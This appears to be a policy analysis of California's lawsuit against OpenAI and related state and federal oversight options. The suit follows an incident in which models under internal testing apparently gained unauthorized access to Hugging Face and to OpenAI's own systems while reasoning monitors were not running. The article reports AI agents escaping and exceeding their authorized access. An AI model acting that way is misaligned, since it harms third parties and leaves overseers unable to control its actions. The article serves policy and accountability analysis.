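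Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are OpenAI's for-profit company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The suit has two legal grounds:

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight.
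- **Public nuisance.** The state alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

Bonta is asking the court to order the defendants to stop these practices, abate the nuisance, pay restitution, and give up any profits from the violations. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

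The complaint's caption does not list SB 53 among the statutes behind the suit. California could still try to invoke it, because a plaintiff can treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice, but news reports of the suit mention no such claim.

The claim about misleading statements looks strongest. California says OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under constant oversight, while OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident." The nuisance claim is harder because the attack mainly harmed one company. But California courts have interpreted public nuisance broadly. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for home use when they knew it was dangerous.

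If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if the judge counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, a total that was so high largely because the company had sent out so many misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models would matter more for safety than the money.

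OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. These disclosures may help OpenAI argue that its practices were normal for the industry, but they don't rebut the claim that it misdescribed those practices.

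The suit would probably survive most federal proposals to override state AI laws, because those proposals preserve generally applicable laws. OpenAI would have a better preemption argument against a court order specifying how it must test models if Congress had by then given a federal agency the job of regulating that testing.

### California's agreement with OpenAI

Bonta has a source of leverage that most attorneys general lack. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. In October 2025 he agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to reorganize its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In return, OpenAI made commitments set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

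- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit board's safety committee can halt the release of a model.
- Senior executives will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, or more often if needed.
- The nonprofit will give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as moving either headquarters out of California.

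Unlike SB 53, the agreement lets California question why OpenAI accepted a particular risk. Bonta could ask, for example, whether directors put speed ahead of the mission when OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, three days after agents crashed one of its servers. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco court.

He would first need to know what the directors were told. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier escapes. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The committee does sometimes use its powers, since its chair has testified that it formally delayed two models.

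The agreement gives California no right to inspect models. It requires OpenAI's nonprofit to pay for outside experts, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice, so Bonta cannot use that money to investigate a break-in.

OpenAI has met at least one of its deadlines. It had a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It named the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September, about six weeks early, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of OpenAI. Delaware obtained similar commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Other states have no such agreement with OpenAI, and California has none with Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI.

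### Florida's suit under general law

Florida has no frontier AI law, but it sued OpenAI more than five months before California did. Its June 1 complaint concerns harm to ChatGPT users and contains ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). Florida is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation, four times the rate under California's Unfair Competition Law. Its attorney general is also trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

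Florida may find it easier to prove harm because it can point to injured users, while California has to persuade a judge that an attack on one company endangered the public. But California does not have to show exactly how a chatbot conversation led someone to hurt themselves, a link OpenAI will surely dispute in Florida.

Boone reports that by November at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. If Congress replaced differing state AI laws with one rule, as some companies want, those companies would still face suits like these before different judges and juries, unless Congress also displaced ordinary consumer protection and injury law.

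General law works best after something has gone wrong. A state can sue over a false safety claim before anyone is hurt, but it first has to find out that the claim is false. In this case, the first public sign of trouble came from the victim.

### The missing risk tiers

A possible violation of SB 53 has been visible on OpenAI's website. In May 2026 the company published the safety framework that the law requires, promising to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and to assign each danger a risk tier from one to three. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in September that OpenAI had since released three models without publishing any tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) identifies them as a preview of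 GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It published assessments of the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older, voluntary policy. But the Midas Project says the framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the July attack had just illustrated.

OpenAI's best defense may be that it promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them, and could have assigned them privately. That defense would be incomplete, because SB 53 also requires OpenAI to publish risk summaries at release. The allegation is strong enough for Bonta to ask for the tiers. If OpenAI never assigned them, it violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework.

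At $1 million per violation, penalties for three models would total at most $3 million, or $12 million if a judge counted each missing tier separately. California is not known to have sought any penalty under SB 53. OpenAI also denied an earlier allegation that the Midas Project made in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

Enforcing a company's own promises can also encourage it to promise less. Not For Private Gain finds OpenAI's SB 53 framework weaker than its older Preparedness Framework, which commits OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches certain critical capabilities. The SB 53 framework has no such commitment. It also applies largely to released models, although the July attack came from models under internal testing.

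### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaching another company's security and exposing its confidential information. It also wanted them to protect the whole development process better against cyberattacks. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and supported SB 53 only after he signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

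Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply. Legislators could avoid most of that problem by applying the new rules only to large frontier developers.

A more serious weakness is that OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers attacks on third parties but not breaches of the company's own systems. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to those systems, which state officials would want to know about. Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI and have developers report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. They would also give officials power to write detailed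 reporting rules and investigate.

California does not appear to have passed any of these changes. Only days remained in the legislative session when OpenAI made its request, and in late November Newsom was still asking legislators to expand the state's AI safety protections. New York may not need a new statute, because its AI office can add reporting requirements by rule.

### Who can check what a developer says

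In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to trust companies to manage their own risks while giving governments the means to verify the companies' claims. They think California still needs stronger independent evaluation of models and better information about serious incidents.

So far the law has relied much more on trust than on verification. It does not require audits, while SB 1047 would have required them every year. Outsiders investigated the July attack only because OpenAI allowed it, and OpenAI set the terms. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only activity from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular behavior in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. Those are two of the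 main questions in California's lawsuit.

The Office of Emergency Services has more than a thousand employees, but most of its work concerns fires, floods and earthquakes. It explains SB 53 reporting on the web page of its existing cybersecurity unit, the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. It has recruited some specialists, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report. But another of the report's writers has gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for these specialists.

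The attorney general's office is much better equipped for a lawsuit. California's Department of Justice has more than 4,500 employees and a budget of over $1 billion a year, and the complaint names eight of its lawyers besides Bonta. If those lawyers can get OpenAI's internal messages, they can compare them with the company's public statements. They will need engineers to judge whether the testing environment was secure enough.

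New York is starting from a better position. Its AI office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which has well over a thousand employees and has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers since 2017. Fees from developers will make the office less dependent on the state budget. It still has to hire people who understand frontier models, because enforcing cybersecurity rules does little to prepare staff to judge whether a model is hiding its capabilities.

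Serious testing is expensive, which is a problem for state governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the national government, has had about £66 million a year. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 would fund the institute for a little over four days.

### What federal agencies could do

The federal government has more expertise than most states, but little power designed for this kind of incident. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models under agreements that companies sign voluntarily. It could ask OpenAI about the break-in, but could not compel an answer, order changes or impose a fine. The center is not known to have taken any public action over the attack. Its budget has also been small; its predecessor received $10 million for the 2024 budget year.

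The department's export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June, are poorly suited to making a company secure its own tests.

The FTC could do much more. It can demand documents and sue companies for deceptive claims about safety, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that it can also treat poor data security as an unfair practice. To prove unfairness, it would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. Its usual remedy is an order, often lasting 20 years, with fines if the company breaks it. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also took away its main way of winning refunds directly in court. California can ask for penalties and restitution immediately.

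In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (October 2), Duball described reports that an FTC inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. The FTC is not known to have brought a case over the break-in. Duball also reported that companies were starting to adopt President Trump's self-regulatory safety framework. The framework is voluntary, but a company that publicly promised to follow it and then broke that promise could face a deception claim from the FTC or a state.

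Federal criminal law covers hacking, but the main computer crime statute generally requires that a person intentionally gained access without permission. No OpenAI employee is known to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead when a frontier model threatens national security, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy for that work. But some state laws restrict what officials may do with the summaries of internal risk they collect from developers. A state agency could therefore receive an early warning about an unreleased model, lack the expertise to assess it, and be unable to share it with people who have that expertise.
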